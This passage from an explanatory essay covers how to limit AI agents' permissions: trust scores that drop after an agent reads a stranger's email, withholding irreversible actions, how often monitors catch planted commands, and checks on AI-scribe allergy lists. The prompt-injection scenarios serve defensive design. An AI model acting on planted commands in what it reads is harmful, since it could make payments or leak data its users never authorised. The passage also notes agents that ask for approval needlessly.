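This protection makes the agent less useful. The first model can't plan for a request such as "do what the client asks in this email", because the steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read. Someone also has to write the policies. Strict policies send users many approval requests, which they tend to approve without reading.

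Shi and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's permissions continuously. They would label data by source as it comes in, and lower the agent's trust score after it reads something doubtful. An action can go ahead only if trust is high enough for its risk:

(trust in the data × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action ≥ threshold

In this invented example, the software uses two thresholds. It allows actions that score 2 or more, asks the user about those between 1 and 2, and refuses the rest. Trust in the plan stays at 0.9, but trust in the data falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the agent opens an email from a stranger.

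| Action | Risk | Before the email | After the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | 0.2 | 4.05, allow | 1.35, ask |
| Pay an invoice | 0.6 | 1.35, ask | 0.45, refuse |

An agent that refuses to pay an invoice after reading a stranger's email is being sensible, but one that asks for approval before drafting a reply is a nuisance, because agents open strangers' emails all day. Whether the scheme works also depends on where its numbers come from. Trust and risk have no natural common unit, so someone has to tune the thresholds using records of what went wrong.

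Source tracking also doesn't establish whether a statement is true. A label can correctly show that an AI scribe wrote an allergy list and that no doctor has confirmed it, even when the list omits the patient's penicillin allergy.

### When to withhold the permission

For some actions, it may be better not to rely on checks at all. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that an agent's owner should withhold permission for actions whose harm could be both irreversible and intolerable. The two work for the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, and they call the paper preliminary.

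They compare AI agents with bank loans. A bank can hold capital against bad loans because money can make good a loss of money. No reserve can restore deleted data or make leaked records private again. Nagaraj and Lee try to prove that review and recovery can't solve this problem, however much an organisation spends on them. The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. Total harm is a sum of separate losses, and each safeguard shrinks some of them by a predictable fraction.
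2. With enough review or recovery, the recoverable losses shrink towards zero.
3. Only prevention reduces the catastrophic, irreversible losses. Each catastrophe costs at least *θ*.
4. The organisation judges the agent by its average loss in the worst share of sessions, under the worst of a fixed list of attack scenarios.

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe per session in the worst scenario. If the organisation looks at the worst 1% of sessions, *τ* is 0.99. If *B* is the highest average loss it will accept in those sessions, review and recovery are certain to fail whenever

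*θ* × min(1, *p* ÷ (1 − *τ*)) > *B*

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, about 0.59% of sessions end in a catastrophe costing at least $50,000. Catastrophes therefore make up more than half of the worst 1% of sessions, and the average loss in that group is nearly $30,000 or more. The bank will accept an average of only $2,500 for that group. Nagaraj and Lee stress that these numbers are illustrative.

The result follows from the assumptions, but it depends mostly on the third. If review can't reduce catastrophic losses, more review won't help. In practice, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, a reviewer can sometimes stop an irreversible action, for instance by rejecting a payment before the agent sends it. If review stops a share *q* of catastrophes, the minimum loss shrinks to 1 − *q* times its former size, and review can replace some prevention. They also count it as prevention when an irreversible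 action has to go through a separate system with its own authorisation. The same human approval could therefore count as useless review or effective prevention, depending on how the designer describes it.

Some catastrophes in the example cost far more than $50,000, and a simulation put the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions at about $148,000. Review would have to stop at least 98% of catastrophes to bring that average down to $2,500. Neither Anthropic's automated checker (89%) nor its human testers (14%) reached that level with planted commands. With these numbers, withholding the permission is the right choice even though the third assumption is too strong. But if the bank could accept an average loss of $20,000 in those sessions, a check that stopped 87% of catastrophes would be enough.

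The argument therefore doesn't justify forbidding every irreversible action. Sending an email is irreversible, for example, but most organisations can tolerate a bad one. An owner should withhold a permission when the harm would be permanent and intolerable and no available check is reliable enough. Withholding it also stops the agent from doing useful things that need the same permission. In the paper's model, a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review, but the cheapest acceptable design still removes 99% of the catastrophic risk by prevention.

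Withholding permissions limits what software can do, but much of the harm that passes from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones comes from what the software leads people to believe. An AI scribe that can't prescribe drugs can still leave a penicillin allergy out of a patient's notes, and a doctor who relies on those notes may then prescribe penicillin.

### Checking, auditing and reclassifying

An organisation that can't put everything in the top tier, or forbid everything dangerous, has three more remedies for errors that travel as information.

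An organization can check data when someone is about to use it for something important. Suppose that doctors write a million AI-assisted summaries a year and prescribe penicillin after one visit in 20. If each allergy check takes one minute, checking every summary takes about 16,700 hours, while checking before each penicillin prescription takes about 830. The later check can also catch allergies that a doctor forgot to type or that an old record never contained.

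As with other reviews, the check needs a source other than the AI's output, such as the patient. A second AI tool may add little. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, agents that shared one model tended to fail together, so using more of them gave almost no extra protection. Checking at the point of use also works only for facts that someone knows to look for. A doctor can routinely ask about allergies, but can't ask about every symptom a summary might have left out.

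Sampled audits can find errors that nobody thought to look for, but they can easily miss dangerous errors because these are rare. With the middle guesses from the allergy example, 0.6% of summaries for patients who mention a penicillin allergy still omit the allergy after the doctor's review. If one patient in ten mentions such an allergy, that is 0.06% of all summaries. An auditor who compares 150 random summaries with their recordings has only a 9% chance of finding a case, and would need to compare about 5,000 for a 95% chance.

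An auditor who samples only visits in which the recording mentions penicillin would need about 500 visits. Low-tier audits should therefore focus on content that a high-stakes decision could depend on, with a smaller random sample to catch unexpected problems. These audits require the organisation to keep the recordings for a while. They mainly protect later patients, but an auditor who finds a pattern of errors can also search for the records already affected and have them corrected.

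The remaining remedy is to reclassify a task when its use changes. IMDRF treats identical products as distinct devices if they are meant for different contexts. Nagaraj and Lee, like Stanford, would also reassess an agent whenever its underlying AI model changes. Owners can notice such changes because they make them or hear about them from a supplier.

Changes in downstream use are harder to notice. A hospital may connect a new prescribing tool to its records, and the tool may start reading medication lists from AI summaries. Nothing about the scribe has changed, and the people responsible for it may never hear of the connection. Whoever starts using the output should therefore have to report it. A hospital could enforce this by requiring each program to have its own access key for the summaries, issued only after someone has reviewed the intended use. This would cover the software that could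 spread an error to thousands of patients, though not a doctor who reads a summary and remembers it.

### A visit summary that later informs a prescription

A hospital could apply these rules together to an AI summary that may later affect a prescription. Different parts of the summary have different uses, so the hospital doesn't have to put all of it in the top tier.

| Part of the summary | What may depend on it | Rule |
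|---|---|---|
| Allergies | Any later prescription | The scribe may suggest an entry, but only a clinician who has asked the patient may confirm or delete one |
| Current drugs and doses | Repeat prescriptions and interaction warnings | The same, with a comparison against pharmacy records |
| Symptoms and history | The next doctor's diagnosis | The doctor reviews the text, and auditors compare a sample with recordings |
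| Preferred pharmacy and appointment times | Little beyond convenience | No extra check |

The rule for allergies follows Biba, since the scribe can't change trusted data and a person has to raise the integrity level of anything it suggests. The rule also provides the separation described in IEC 62304. If the prescribing software reads only the confirmed list, a fault in the scribe's free text can't reach it directly.

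The hospital also has to make omissions visible. An empty allergy field could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, so the record should distinguish "none, confirmed by the patient on 3 March" from "not confirmed". Confirmations should also expire. Otherwise, the March answer could still make a patient appear safe after they developed an allergy in June and mentioned it at a visit.

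For penicillin, the hospital could go further and have the ordering software refuse the drug until someone had confirmed the patient's allergies for that prescription. Suppose staff actually ask in 95% of cases, and 95% of allergic patients know about their allergy and can answer. The middle estimate of patients harmed would then fall from 30 to about 3 per million summaries of visits in which a patient mentioned the allergy. The figures are invented, but most of the reduction would come from a question that takes less than a minute.

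An absolute block would also cause harm. A patient who arrives unconscious with a severe infection can't answer questions, and a delay in treatment could be fatal. The hospital would need an approved alternative drug or an emergency override. With an override, the safeguard again depends partly on a doctor's judgement under pressure, so the hospital should count how often doctors use it. If they override the block for one prescription in ten, they are treating it as another warning to click through.
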